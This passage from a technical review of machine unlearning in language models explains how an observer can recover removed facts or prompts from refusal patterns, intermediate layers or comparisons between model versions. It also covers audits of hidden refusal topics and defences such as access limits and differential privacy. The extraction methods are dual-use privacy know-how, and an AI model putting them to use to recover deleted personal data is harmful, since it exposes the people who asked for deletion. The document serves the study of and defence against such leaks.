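An observer who combines many replies can do much better. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* studied Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B after unlearning with DPO, NPO or the method from *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which makes the activations for removed questions resemble those for questions the model cannot answer. The benchmarks were *TOFU*, DUSK, which has overlapping forget and retain data, and PISTOL, which contains invented contracts between companies. Using only the models' text output, the researchers looked for questions that a model refused to answer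 about one subject but answered about others.

This identified the removed person or pair of companies in every run. There were 71 candidates in DUSK, 223 in *TOFU* and 552 in PISTOL, and the researchers asked between 500 and 5,000 questions, depending on the benchmark. They then reconstructed the removed questions, with these average results:

| Benchmark | Share of removed questions found | Share of reconstructed questions that were correct |
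|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 95% | 66% |
| *TOFU* | 87% | 58% |

A reconstructed question counted as correct if it concerned the same person and topic as a removed question. For instance, "When was Jaime Vasquez born?" matched a question about whether the details of his birth are documented. The researchers often recovered the subject of a question rather than the exact fact it asked for.

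The perfect identification rate covers nine combinations of model and method, but only one removed target per benchmark. In *TOFU*, the target was always Vasquez, an invented author. When the researchers removed two people at once, using four pairs, both always ranked above everyone else. But the observer also had to judge how many people had been removed, and got the number right in only 26 of 36 runs.

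The observer started with a lot of help. They knew many questions that the developer had kept, which also mentioned the removed person or companies. The questions also followed regular forms, with only 18 in DUSK and 34 in PISTOL. TOFU had 3,606 forms, which the researchers reduced to 74 general ones. If a hospital removed every mention of a patient, the retained questions would not include the patient's name, and the observer would have to get it elsewhere.

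The researchers recovered 94% of the questions removed with NPO, compared with 97% for DPO and 78% for LUNAR. The NPO result is surprising because the method lowers the probability of the true answer without teaching the model to refuse. By contrast, when Shen and colleagues asked a model treated with NPO for the date of an invented contract, it gave a wrong date instead of declining. In *FUMA*, too, GPT-4 could hardly tell from the replies which question was missing. The squeezing effect may explain the difference, since a refusal that was already a likely reply could gain much of the probability that the true answer lost. If so, the same method may produce refusals in one model and invented facts in another.

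Tests of unlearning usually check whether the model still gives the forgotten answer, but *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* found that the result does not predict whether an observer can find the forgotten question. After NPO unlearning on the PISTOL dataset, the model's replies shared no words with the true answers, which is a perfect score for forgetting, yet the researchers recovered 96% of the removed questions.

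### Secret removals and published policies

When a developer has announced that its model will not give instructions for making weapons, a refusal to give them is little evidence that the developer also removed the relevant knowledge, because the model would refuse either way.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* gives the example of a clinical assistant whose developer has suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. A question about that link already names both the patient and the treatment. If the assistant answers the same question about other patients but declines for this one, an observer has strong grounds to suspect the diagnosis. The suspicion could still be wrong, because people also ask companies to delete false records.

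If the assistant had a published rule never to discuss any patient's treatment, refusing to discuss one patient's would no longer be an exception. Observers need to know a model's general policy before they can interpret a single refusal, because the policy affects how often the model ordinarily refuses.

Some audits try to list everything a model declines to discuss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) first tested its method on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. The abstract reports that the method found 31 of these, although the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28.

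The audit found that DeepSeek-R1-70B declined to discuss Taiwan, protests, human rights and other topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Llama-3.3-70B, the model on which it is based, discussed the same topics. Perplexity, an AI company, had released a version of DeepSeek's model that it described as free of this censorship. The audit found no topics that this version declined at full precision, but it found ten groups of topics that the version declined after compression to 8-bit numbers. Perplexity had been serving customers the compressed version, and had fixed the problem by April 2025.

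Rager and colleagues cannot tell whether developers intended a refusal or whether the model generalised too widely from its training. Even a sign that accompanies nearly every refusal can be weak evidence of one. DeepSeek's model skipped its usual written reasoning before 96% of refusals. But in a test set with equal numbers of refusals and other replies, only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals. The model must therefore have skipped its reasoning before about 64% of the other replies, so it was only 1.5 times as likely to skip it before a refusal.

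### Whether refusal training suppresses the answer itself

There is little direct evidence that refusal training or safety fine-tuning pushes a hidden answer below its natural probability. The forgotten-prompts study does not compare the answers' probabilities with those in a retrained model. Tiwary and colleagues compare them with the original model instead, as do the main studies of safety fine-tuning.

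*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* reports that the removed answers kept an average probability of about 0.6 under each of the three methods. This is presumably an average per token, which common words could keep high even if the name or date had become very unlikely. It cannot be the probability of whole answers, because it was 0.51 after NPO on PISTOL, and a model would normally write an answer that had more than half the probability, but these models did not. The figure suggests that the refusals, rather than extremely low probabilities, revealed the removed questions.

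Research on safety fine-tuning also suggests that it mostly makes refusals more likely. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared how Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training predict the text of harmful answers. Their predictions differed mainly at the first few tokens, where a refusal would begin, and much less at later ones, where most of the facts would be.

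Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a model without safety training continues it fairly confidently, so training has little to correct in the later words. Their mathematical argument bounds the updates at the start of training and assumes the model predicts these later words with near certainty, but the probability they measured for each one was closer to 0.5.

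This pattern may not hold for newer training methods. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as affecting little beyond the first few tokens. But *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports changes that stay large throughout the reply. These studies use KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ but not whether a particular word became more or less likely.

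DPO's formula allows over-suppression. The strength of its updates is 1/(1 + *R*ᵇ), where *b* is a positive number that Tiwary and colleagues set to 0.1. *R* is the factor by which the refusal has become more likely, multiplied by the factor by which the true answer has become less likely.

At the start, *R* is 1 and the strength is 0.5. If the refusal's probability then rises from one in a million to nearly 1, while the answer becomes 1,000 times less likely, *R* grows to about a billion and the strength falls to 0.11, still more than a fifth of its starting value. The refusal can hardly become more likely, so further training mostly lowers the answer's probability, and the formula doesn't stop this decline at the natural level.

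In practice, the effect of refusal training is harder to predict. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, but they refused less often afterwards. Gemma-2B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B's from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the training examples, both the preferred and the rejected reply were refusals, and training against the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one.

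### What it costs to hide a refusal

A developer can make a removed item less conspicuous by having the model refuse more ordinary questions. In the invented example, raising the ordinary refusal rate from 3% to 30% lowers the likelihood ratio from 30 to 3. An observer then needs nine or ten refusals to get as much evidence as three gave before, but users lose answers to another 27 of every 100 ordinary questions. To hide the item completely, the model would have to refuse 90% of ordinary questions.

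The model stays more useful if it declines extra questions only about a small group. A hospital could choose 19 other patients at random and have its assistant decline questions about all 20. An observer who knew of the scheme would have a one-in-20 chance of picking the right patient. But staff would lose answers about the other 19, and each of those patients would come under some suspicion.

Broader refusals do not always hide the target. On PISTOL, treated models also declined questions about related pairs of companies. Because of these extra refusals, an observer who asked every possible question once found the right pair in only 89% of runs, but the more selective search still found it every time. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* also argues that varying the wording of refusals is unlikely to help much, because an observer can recognise their meaning and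 combine evidence from many replies.

Tiwary and colleagues propose replacing refusals with ordinary-looking answers. The original model drafts a reply, and a check compares how likely the draft is under the original and treated models. If the gap suggests removed information, the original model tries again without the words that carried the rejected draft's content. In one test, this narrowed the differences between removal methods but did not eliminate the signal. An observer's score for distinguishing removed questions from new ones differed from chance by 0.10 to 0.37 before the change, depending on the method, and by 0.11 to 0.15 afterwards.

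The loss of correct answers varied widely. With the largest model on *TOFU*, the system gave more correct information about retained authors than the treated models did alone. But on *MUSE*'s news articles, the average share of correct details in answers about retained articles fell from 57% to 38%. The forget and retain sets shared many names and phrases, so the check often rejected correct answers about articles the developer meant to keep.

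The system also keeps the original model in use, and its weights still contain the removed knowledge. Tiwary and colleagues want developers to be able to show people that they have honoured a deletion request, so for some removal methods the researchers widen the gap between the two models on the removed data. They warn that someone who obtained the weights could use this gap to work out what the developer deleted.

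## Learning what was removed by comparing layers or model versions

An observer may know that a developer removed Nikolai Abilov's birthplace from a model without knowing which city it was. Over-suppression can reveal the city by making its final probability too low. Comparing the city's probability across the treated model's layers can also reveal it, as can comparing the treated model with the version from before the removal.

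### Comparing layers inside one model

A language model builds up its prediction over many layers and normally converts only the last layer's activations into logits. The logit lens, an interpretability tool, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to get provisional probabilities for the next token. In a hypothetical example, "Astana" might have a probability of 0.01 at layer 10, 0.40 at layer 18 and almost zero at the last layer. The model's reply would then omit the city, but a researcher could still find it by applying the logit lens at layer 18.

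In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) took 587 facts that GPT-J, an openly released model, could state in one token. For each fact, they used ROME, a method that edits the weights of a single layer, to make the model reply "dummy" instead. The deleted answer often ranked high at middle layers and then vanished. Because the probability of such an answer rises and later falls, the tokens whose probability changed most between neighbouring layers, in either direction, were good candidates for the deleted answer.

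The researchers counted a fact as recovered if the true answer was among 20 candidates, because someone might be able to check 20 guesses, as with a password. They recovered 38% of the deleted facts this way, and 18% with a single candidate. The highest rate was 89%, on another set of questions with MEMIT, a method that spreads the edit over several layers. Some of these successes may be luck, since 20 guesses at a country will sometimes include the right one.

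When Patil and colleagues minimised an answer's probability directly instead of training a substitute reply, the best rate of recovering the answer from the model's layers was lower in all four combinations of editing method and question set. With ROME on the original facts, for example, it was 25% instead of 38%.

They then tried several defences, but none worked against every test. One protected the middle layers by training the model to spread its provisional probabilities there as evenly as possible. This cut the recovery rate from 38% to 2.4%, but asking rephrased questions and sampling several replies still recovered 28% of the answers without access to the weights. Another defence kept the answer out of the top ranks at each layer, but the changes between layers still revealed it 20% of the time. Adding rephrased questions to the editing did not help against new rephrasings.

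The final logits of a single model can also be enough to recover removed information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes by considering only the logits of tokens relevant to a postcode. The true characters must still have ranked at or near the top of those tokens, which is a sign of incomplete removal. Over-suppression would have put them near the bottom.

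### What a second version adds

Someone comparing two versions of a model looks for text whose probability fell when the developer removed the data. The table repeats the earlier invented figures for Abilov's birthplace and adds the change from the original model.

| City | Before removal | After retraining | Change | After over-suppression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | 0.90 | 0.04 | 22.5 times less likely | 0.000000001 | 900 million times less likely |
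| Almaty | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 times more likely | 0.05 | 5 times more likely |
| Karaganda | 0.005 | 0.04 | 8 times more likely | 0.04 | 8 times more likely |
| Shymkent | 0.005 | 0.03 | 6 times more likely | 0.03 | 6 times more likely |

Astana is the only city on the list whose probability fell after retraining, so anyone who has both versions of the model can pick it out by comparing them. The retrained model alone gives no sign that Astana was the removed answer.

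The original model would name Astana anyway if asked. In a case like this, the second version mainly helps the observer learn which parts of the original model's knowledge the developer chose to remove.

If the original model had only half learned a fact, comparing it with the retrained model can help recover the fact. Suppose the original gives Almaty a probability of 0.15 and Astana 0.10, while the retrained model gives them 0.16 and 0.04. The original's top answer is Almaty. But retraining cut Astana's probability by 60% and slightly raised Almaty's, so the comparison points to Astana.

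Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, showed that comparing a model before and after an update can reveal phrases from the new training data. They trained a network on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 25,000 more tokens from a newsgroup about the Middle East. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the newsgroup and never in the comments. It ranked second when they searched for the phrases beginning with "Turkey" that had gained the most probability, but was not in the top 10,000 when they searched using only the updated network.

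That experiment added data, but deleting data allows the same comparison with the two versions swapped. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warned that if a company honours a deletion request by releasing a retrained model, it may expose the data the person wanted deleted.

### Extraction after exact retraining

Wu, Pang and colleagues tested this warning on larger language models in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for two epochs and the smaller Phi-1.5 for three, which they considered a realistic amount of training. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained models, leaving out a tenth of the data.

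The observer knew the beginning of each removed text and tried to continue it. The beginning was the first half of each sentence for news articles from *MUSE*, and the question about an invented author for *TOFU*. The method starts from the retrained model's predictions and favours words that the original model rates more highly. The table shows how often the continuation matched the removed text in full.

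| Removed data | Model | Retrained version alone | Original version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama-2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Retraining worked well against an observer who had only the final model. The original version was the main source of the leak, especially for Llama-2 on news articles, where it accounted for 38.4 of the 43.8 percentage points. Comparing the two versions helped the observer most when the original had memorised the text moderately well, and it helped less with more epochs of training.

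Wu and colleagues also made 1,000 artificial patient records, trained a model on them for 11 epochs and retrained it without 100 of them. They assumed an observer who knew a few details, such as a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. The observer could recover none of the removed records exactly from the retrained model alone, 14% from the original alone and 21% from the two together.

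These final models had never trained on the removed data, so this kind of leak does not require over-suppression. The evidence comes from comparing the final model with the earlier version, even if the final model looks ordinary.

Comparing versions can also reveal content that a developer added. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent that could see how finetuning had changed a model's activations was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of that training than agents that could only chat with the models.

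### Reconstruction without a starting text

An observer often does not have the beginning of a removed text. The method in *TRACE* (2026) needs only the weights of both versions. Its first signal comes from the model's first layer, which holds a list of numbers for each token. In most of the models tested, unlearning changed these lists only for tokens that appeared in the text used for unlearning, which greatly narrows down the words to consider. The second signal is a rise in perplexity, because the original model predicts removed text well and the treated model predicts it much worse.

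In the best-known result, researchers used gradient ascent to make Llama-2 7B unlearn question-and-answer pairs from *TOFU*, eight at a time in ten separate trials, and then reconstructed 95% of the pairs. Ranking candidates by the original model's perplexity alone recovered 29%, and even that test used the list of tokens obtained by comparing the weights.

A pair counted as reconstructed if any of the method's outputs contained all of the pair's words in the right order. The 95% figure measures the share of removed pairs the method found, but not how many of its outputs were false. An observer would have to tell the correct reconstructions from the false ones. When the researchers removed 128 pairs at once, the rate fell to 71%.

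The models had trained on the data for five epochs before the removal, compared with two for Llama-2 in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. When NPO was used to remove news articles from TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the rate rose with more training, from 51% after four epochs to 84% after six. A text that a model has seen only once in a huge training collection would probably be much harder to reconstruct, so the 95% figure probably doesn't apply to it.

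Using only the token probabilities of both versions gave weaker results. Without the weights, the observer has no list of affected tokens and has to search the whole vocabulary. For TinyLlama after five epochs, the rate fell from 76% with the weights to 55% without them.

### Whether over-suppression makes the leak worse

In the four-city example, Astana's probability falls 22.5-fold without over-suppression and 900-million-fold with it, but Astana stands out either way. The larger fall should help more when many other probabilities have also changed, as they do after retraining, because a modest fall is easier to miss among those changes.

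With original models trained for four epochs, *TRACE* reconstructed 51% of the news samples after NPO, but only 5% after exact retraining. Using probabilities alone, it still reconstructed 27.5% after NPO. The gap between NPO and retraining could mean that over-suppression helps the observer, but it could also reflect how much else changes in the model. NPO makes small changes aimed at the removed text, while retraining produces a new model that differs from the old one in many unrelated ways. The removed text could therefore stand out more after NPO because less of the rest has changed.

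The amount of unlearning is a better guide. The researchers varied the number of unlearning epochs for TinyLlama and found little effect on reconstruction. In their main experiments, including the one that produced the 95% result, they used the checkpoint whose average perplexity on the removed and retained data was closest to a retrained model's, although some individual answers may still have been far too unlikely.

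Wu and colleagues found the opposite contrast between NPO and retraining, with retraining exposing more of the removed answers. For Phi-1.5 on *TOFU*, they recovered 7.0% of these answers from the original model alone. Adding a retrained version raised this to 12.0%, but adding a version treated with gradient ascent raised it only to 7.3%, and adding one treated with NPO only to 8.0%.

Gradient ascent alone over-suppressed the removed answers. The overlap between the model's continuations and those answers was 0.24, compared with 0.44 after retraining. Combining gradient ascent with training on the retain set brought the overlap back to 0.44, and the observer recovered more from this version, 9.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to general damage. Their method builds on the treated model's predictions, so it works less well when that model has become bad at writing. They also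 used a weaker setting of their method for the treated models than for the retrained one, which may explain part of the gap.

The two methods use the treated model differently, which may explain why they disagree. *TRACE* scores fluency with the original model, so damage to the treated model should harm the search less. Neither study stops one treatment above, at and below the natural level and compares the leaks for the same items, which would isolate the effect of over-suppression. The test of unlearning epochs comes closest, and it shows no sign that further unlearning makes this leak much worse.

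### Exposure of data that stays in the model

Deleting some people's data can also affect people who never asked for a deletion. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the 5,000 images most exposed to membership inference from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and retrained the classifiers. Before the removal, a test that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images from outside the training set identified 1.5% of the training images. If the remaining images had stayed as safe as before, the figure would have dropped to 0.1%, but it dropped only to 0.6%, probably because images that had been fairly typical became the new outliers. Removing random images had no such effect.

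Someone with access to both versions of a model can learn even more about its training data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who asks for their own data to be deleted, queries an image classifier before and after the deletion, and uses the difference to learn about other people's data. When other images are deleted, the classifier's confidence in an image it has memorised tends to stay the same, while its confidence in an image it never saw shifts more.

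After retraining without 5% of the data, this difference separated retained images from unseen ones with 91% to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of test on a single version was 82% to 86% accurate. However, one retrained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on new images had fallen from 81% to 67%. That drop is surprisingly large for losing 5% of the data, and it would make unseen images easier to spot. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, accuracy on new images hardly changed, and comparing versions was still 82% accurate, against about 70% for a single version.

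*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* extends the comparison to sort items into three groups: forgotten, retained and never seen. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an ordinary membership test correctly labelled 80% of the retained images as training data before the removal and more than 90% after it. A test using both versions of the model correctly labelled 96%. These rates leave out false alarms, so they would also rise if the tests labelled more images as training data regardless of whether they were.

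The paper tests Pythia-70m, a small language model fine-tuned to sort sentences into five categories. After the model was retrained without 2% of the sentences, the three-way comparison was right 74% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among equal groups. The model had memorised its training sentences, scoring 99% on them and 46% on new ones, and memorisation makes such tests much easier. There is still little evidence about retained data in large models that write text.

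### Controlling old versions and probabilities

The most direct protection is to keep the original version away from outsiders after a removal. Companies often keep old versions to undo a faulty update or check that a removal worked, and *TRACE* recommends strict limits on who can use them. Deleting every old copy has drawbacks, since engineers and auditors may have good reasons to keep both versions. A company that lets customers query both versions to confirm a deletion also gives them the access they need to compare the two and learn what was removed.

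Closing access to the old version may come too late. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who saved the original model's probabilities for certain texts can later compare them with the new model's. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues give the example of predictive keyboards, where some users are slow to install the new version and others may have copied the old one.

A service can also stop reporting probabilities, or report only a few. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found this promising because it weakened their comparison without making the model less useful. It helped less in the three-way test on Pythia-70m. When *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* limited the observer to the model's chosen category, the observer's accuracy fell from 74% to 66%, the smallest reduction among the three defences tested. The chosen category still shows whether the model classified a sentence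 correctly before and after the removal.

Hiding the removal among other changes gives only partial protection. Wu and colleagues added up to ten times as much unrelated data as they had removed, but this reduced extraction only slightly. Further training on retained data after gradient ascent made reconstruction harder for *TRACE* but did not prevent it. Adding noise during the removal more than halved the overlap between *TRACE*'s reconstructions and the removed text, but also weakened the removal.

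Differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can affect the model during training, offers a stronger defence because it applies to both versions. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, it made comparing the versions little better than guessing, but it also reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 33% to 43%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues explain that if the guarantee is strong enough to hide a whole batch of data, adding or removing that batch can hardly change what the model can do.

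None of these controls on access works once both sets of weights are public. The developer cannot recall copies of the original that people have downloaded, and anyone with the weights can compute any probabilities they want. Publishing a cleaned version lets those people compare it with the original, which they could not do if the developer had left the original alone. A developer can avoid this by removing the data before the first release, as long as no earlier version trained on the same data is already public.

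## What a natural result of removal would look like

Researchers judge removals by four standards, and a model can meet some but not others. The examples below show how a model that had forgotten Nikolai Abilov's birthplace would have to behave to meet each one.

| Standard | What the model should do when someone asks where Abilov was born |
|---|---|
| Match a retrained model | Give each city the probability it would have after retraining without his biography |
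| Match unseen items | Do about as well as on the birthplaces of authors it never saw |
| Give an uninformed spread | Offer plausible cities without treating the true one differently |
| Express ignorance | Reply that it doesn't know |

### Matching a retrained model

Golatkar and colleagues turned the comparison with a retrained model into an exact definition. Because training involves chance, the definition compares whole distributions of outcomes. Let *D* be the full training data and *D*ᵣ the part that the developer keeps. A removal procedure *S* changes the weights *w*, and *f* is any way of reading the resulting model, such as computing the probability of "Astana". The removal succeeds against *f* when

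KL( *P*(*f*(*S*(*w*)) | *D*) ‖ *P*(*f*(*S*₀(*w*)) | *D*ᵣ) ) = 0.

The first distribution covers the readings an observer might get from a model trained on all the data and then put through removal. The second covers the readings from a model trained only on the kept data. The procedure *S*₀ must not depend on the forgotten data, and it can leave the retrained model unchanged. Without this restriction, *S* could meet the definition by doing nothing, because *S*₀ could retrain the model on the full data.

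KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q*, it is the average of log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) over values *x* drawn from *p*, and it is zero only when *p* and *q* are identical. Here it measures how much evidence one reading gives, on average, that the model was treated rather than retrained. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and *t* nats of evidence multiply the odds by *e*ᵗ.

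Suppose an observer checks only whether a reply names Astana, which has a probability of 0.04 in the retrained model and one in a billion in the over-suppressed one. The divergence is about 0.04 nats, so one reply provides almost no evidence. Two hundred replies from the over-suppressed model provide about 8 nats, which multiplies the odds of over-suppression by roughly 3,500. An observer who reads the logarithm of Astana's probability learns far more. If it averages −3.2 after retraining and −20.7 after over-suppression, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both models, the divergence is 17.5² / (2 × 0.5²), or about 610 nats.

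An observer might also use a reading that the developer never thought of. Golatkar and colleagues prove a lemma that the divergence for any reading *f* is at most the divergence between the two distributions of weights. This is because a reading is computed from the weights, and no calculation can create a difference that the weights do not contain. If treated and retrained weights have the same distribution, every reading has the same distribution for both, so membership inference can do no better than chance.

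A developer could satisfy the definition by setting every weight to zero, but that would destroy the model. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the loss on the kept data plus a multiple of the divergence. For a simple kind of loss function, they derive an update that removes the forgotten data exactly. For neural networks, they add random noise to the weights, adding the most to those that matter least to the kept data.

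A version of this procedure brought the divergence below one nat for a small logistic regression model trained 100 times with different random seeds. The results for neural networks were less convincing. One version of the noise method raised the error on 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images from 0% to 23.3%, close to the 19.3% of a retrained network, but it also raised the error on test images from 14.4% to 19.8%. On the Lacuna-10 faces it removed too little, with an error of 8.0% on the forgotten images instead of 15.3%.

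The researchers also calculated an upper limit on the information left in the network, about 33,000 nats for the 100 CIFAR-10 images. The labels of 100 images in ten classes contain at most 230 nats, so the limit is too loose to guarantee much.

Kurmanji and colleagues report an objection to using retraining as the standard. Thudi and colleagues proved in 2022 that training on two non-overlapping data sets can produce arbitrarily similar weights. Weights that look retrained therefore do not prove that the developer removed anything. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants proof of deletion. It should matter much less to the person whose data was deleted, because an observer who cannot tell the weights apart cannot tell from them whether the data was used.

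Goel and colleagues argued in the same year that a model can also forget successfully without matching the retrained one. Retraining with different settings produces different models, so comparing a removal with only one of them may understate how well it worked. A developer can reduce this problem by fixing the training settings in advance and retraining several times, but unlearning was supposed to avoid retraining even once.

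### Matching unseen items

Held-out data is much easier to obtain than a retrained model. If a model does about as well on forgotten items as on similar items it never saw, an observer has no unusual error rate to look for.

SCRUB with rewinding is designed to produce this result. SCRUB by itself pushes the error on the forget set as high as possible without harming performance on the retained data. For rewinding, the developer saves a copy of the model after every epoch and collects held-out images from the same classes as the forgotten ones. When SCRUB finishes, the developer measures the final model's error on the held-out images, treats that as the natural level, and returns to the saved copy whose error on the forgotten images is closest to it. For example, if the final model gets 20% of the held-out images wrong, and the saved copies get 5%, 18%, 45% and 70% of the forgotten images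 wrong, the developer would choose the copy with 18%.

Kurmanji and colleagues measure the held-out error at the end of SCRUB because the model has forgotten as much as it will by then. If it still classifies some held-out images correctly, that must be because of what it learned from the retained data. This assumes that SCRUB has not damaged the model, since damage would raise the held-out error and set the natural level too high.

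SCRUB needed rewinding in only one of the main tests, where rewinding cut the attacker's accuracy to 58.7%, not far above the level for a retrained network. A rival method that retrains only the last layers from scratch did slightly better in that test, at 53.0%. But when another type of network had to forget a whole class, the attacker's accuracy was 66.5% against the rival method and 52.0% against SCRUB, which didn't need rewinding. In further tests with 100 to 200 forgotten images from one class, rewinding helped most with the smaller forget sets, and the attacker did about as well as against retrained networks.

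Kurmanji and colleagues also tried a stronger attacker, who trains many networks and applies SCRUB to them with different forget sets. For each image, this attacker learns how confident networks tend to be after forgetting it and how confident they tend to be if they were never trained on it. The researchers report that SCRUB with rewinding resisted this attack better than the other methods they tested.

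A similar procedure for a language model would compare the loss on Abilov's birthplace with the loss on the birthplaces of unseen authors. But rewinding matches only an average, and different facts will probably reach their natural levels at different times, so no single saved copy will suit them all.

The held-out items also have to be comparable to the removed ones. If the retained data mentions Abilov's friends and the streets where he grew up, a retrained model may guess his birthplace more easily than that of an author the data never mentions.

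### Giving an uninformed spread of answers

A developer can train the model toward a target instead of watching the error and stopping in time. One such target is an uninformed spread of probability over the possible answers, which looks like an ordinary guess. The developer can describe it without a retrained model or a held-out set.

One way to approach a natural result is to use label smoothing. Ordinary training gives the right class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. With *K* classes and a smoothing rate *a*, label smoothing changes these to 1 − *a* + *a*/*K* and *a*/*K*. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines gradient ascent with a negative smoothing rate. If there are ten classes and *a* is −0.5, the right class has a target of 1.45 and each of the others has −0.05. Gradient ascent reverses the signs, so training pushes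 the probability of the right class down and the probability of each other class slightly up.

Combined with ordinary training, this method can have a stopping point, which plain gradient ascent lacks. If ordinary training has weight *g*₁ and unlearning has weight *g*₂, the analysis by Di and colleagues implies that the right class ends up (*K*/*a*)(1 − *g*₁/*g*₂) + 1 − *K* times as likely as each of the others. With *K* = 10 classes and *g*₁/*g*₂ = 1.5, a smoothing rate of *a* = −0.45 leaves the right class about twice as likely as any other. At −0.50 all ten classes are equally likely, and at −0.55 the right class is one-eleventh as likely as each of the others. A small error in the smoothing rate can therefore turn incomplete removal into over-suppression.

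Di and colleagues tuned their method once to match retraining and once to forget as completely as possible. The table shows the error on the forgotten items when the forget set was a random tenth of the training data. The first two tests use images, and the third uses a language model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic.

| Data | Retrained model | Tuned to match retraining | Tuned for complete forgetting |
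|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 21.7% | 63.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.4% | 7.5% | 35.5% |

The same method can therefore produce a result near the natural level or several times above it, depending on what the developer tunes it for. The tuning goal also affected how easily an attacker could tell forgotten CIFAR-10 images from test images. The attacker was right 50.7% of the time with the retrained network, 52.3% with the network tuned to match it, and 56.4% with the one tuned for complete forgetting.

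Di and colleagues looked for the Streisand effect by comparing the classes their network assigned to forgotten images with those it assigned to test images, and found no big difference. But this comparison didn't include the network's confidence, where Golatkar and colleagues had found the effect.

An even spread of guesses is often unnatural, because a network can usually recognise a dog in a photograph it has never seen. Di and colleagues partly allow for this by setting the smoothing rate separately for each item, reasoning that an item with close lookalikes in the retained data needs less forgetting. For Abilov, a natural result would be for the model to spread its guesses over cities, with more weight on those in Kazakhstan, rather than evenly over the whole vocabulary.

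*Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training target from a language model's own logits. At each position, the method selects the most likely tokens, for example the top 5%. It subtracts *α* times these tokens' logits to get a "forgetting" distribution, and adds the same amount to get a "remembering" one. Training then moves the model towards the forgetting distribution and away from the remembering one. This requires no alternative answers and no second model.

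Among the selected tokens, the subtraction multiplies every difference between logits by 1 − *α*. In the invented example, Astana is 90 times as likely as Almaty before removal. In the forgetting distribution, Astana is still 9.5 times as likely if *α* is 0.5, and the two are equally likely if *α* is 1. If *α* is 1.5, Almaty is 9.5 times as likely as Astana, so the target itself can over-suppress Astana. Training can also push Astana's logit below the target, because the loss rewards the difference between the model's distances from the two distributions. If both distributions stay fixed, this difference keeps growing as Astana's logit falls, although the push gradually weakens.

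On *TOFU*, with 20 authors to forget, the method scored 0.86 for resemblance to a retrained model, which itself scores 1. NPO with training on the retain set scored 0.45. These figures come from each method's best epoch, and a developer without a retrained model would not know which epoch that was.

The results on *MUSE*'s news articles show over-suppression much more plainly. The benchmark's membership inference score is zero for a retrained model. It was −99.8 before the removal and 98.1 after it, so by this measure the articles had become too unfamiliar to the model. Yet the model still answered questions about them too well, scoring 53.2 compared with 33.1 for a retrained model.

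A developer can also train a model directly on alternative answers, as AltPO does. AltPO scored 0.58 in the *TOFU* test. Qin and colleagues object that writing good alternatives often requires knowledge of the subject, and that poor ones leak what was removed. When they asked a model trained with AltPO about an author who had won a Nebula Award for science fiction, it named a different award but still placed him in science fiction.

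Their own method has the same difficulty. One of its replies, which they count as successful forgetting, says that an invented author used to write in English, which is the true answer, and now usually writes in Chinese. Checking that an alternative differs from the original is not enough to show that it is uninformed.

A model trained on a single alternative answer to each question may learn that answer as a new fact and give it an unnaturally high probability. Training on many answers sampled from a model that was not trained on his biography would avoid this, but a developer with such a model would have little need for unlearning.

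### Expressing ignorance

A model that admits it doesn't know is more useful to most people than one that makes up an answer. Shen and colleagues call this quality "controllability" and criticise other removal methods for producing invented facts, gibberish or stock phrases.

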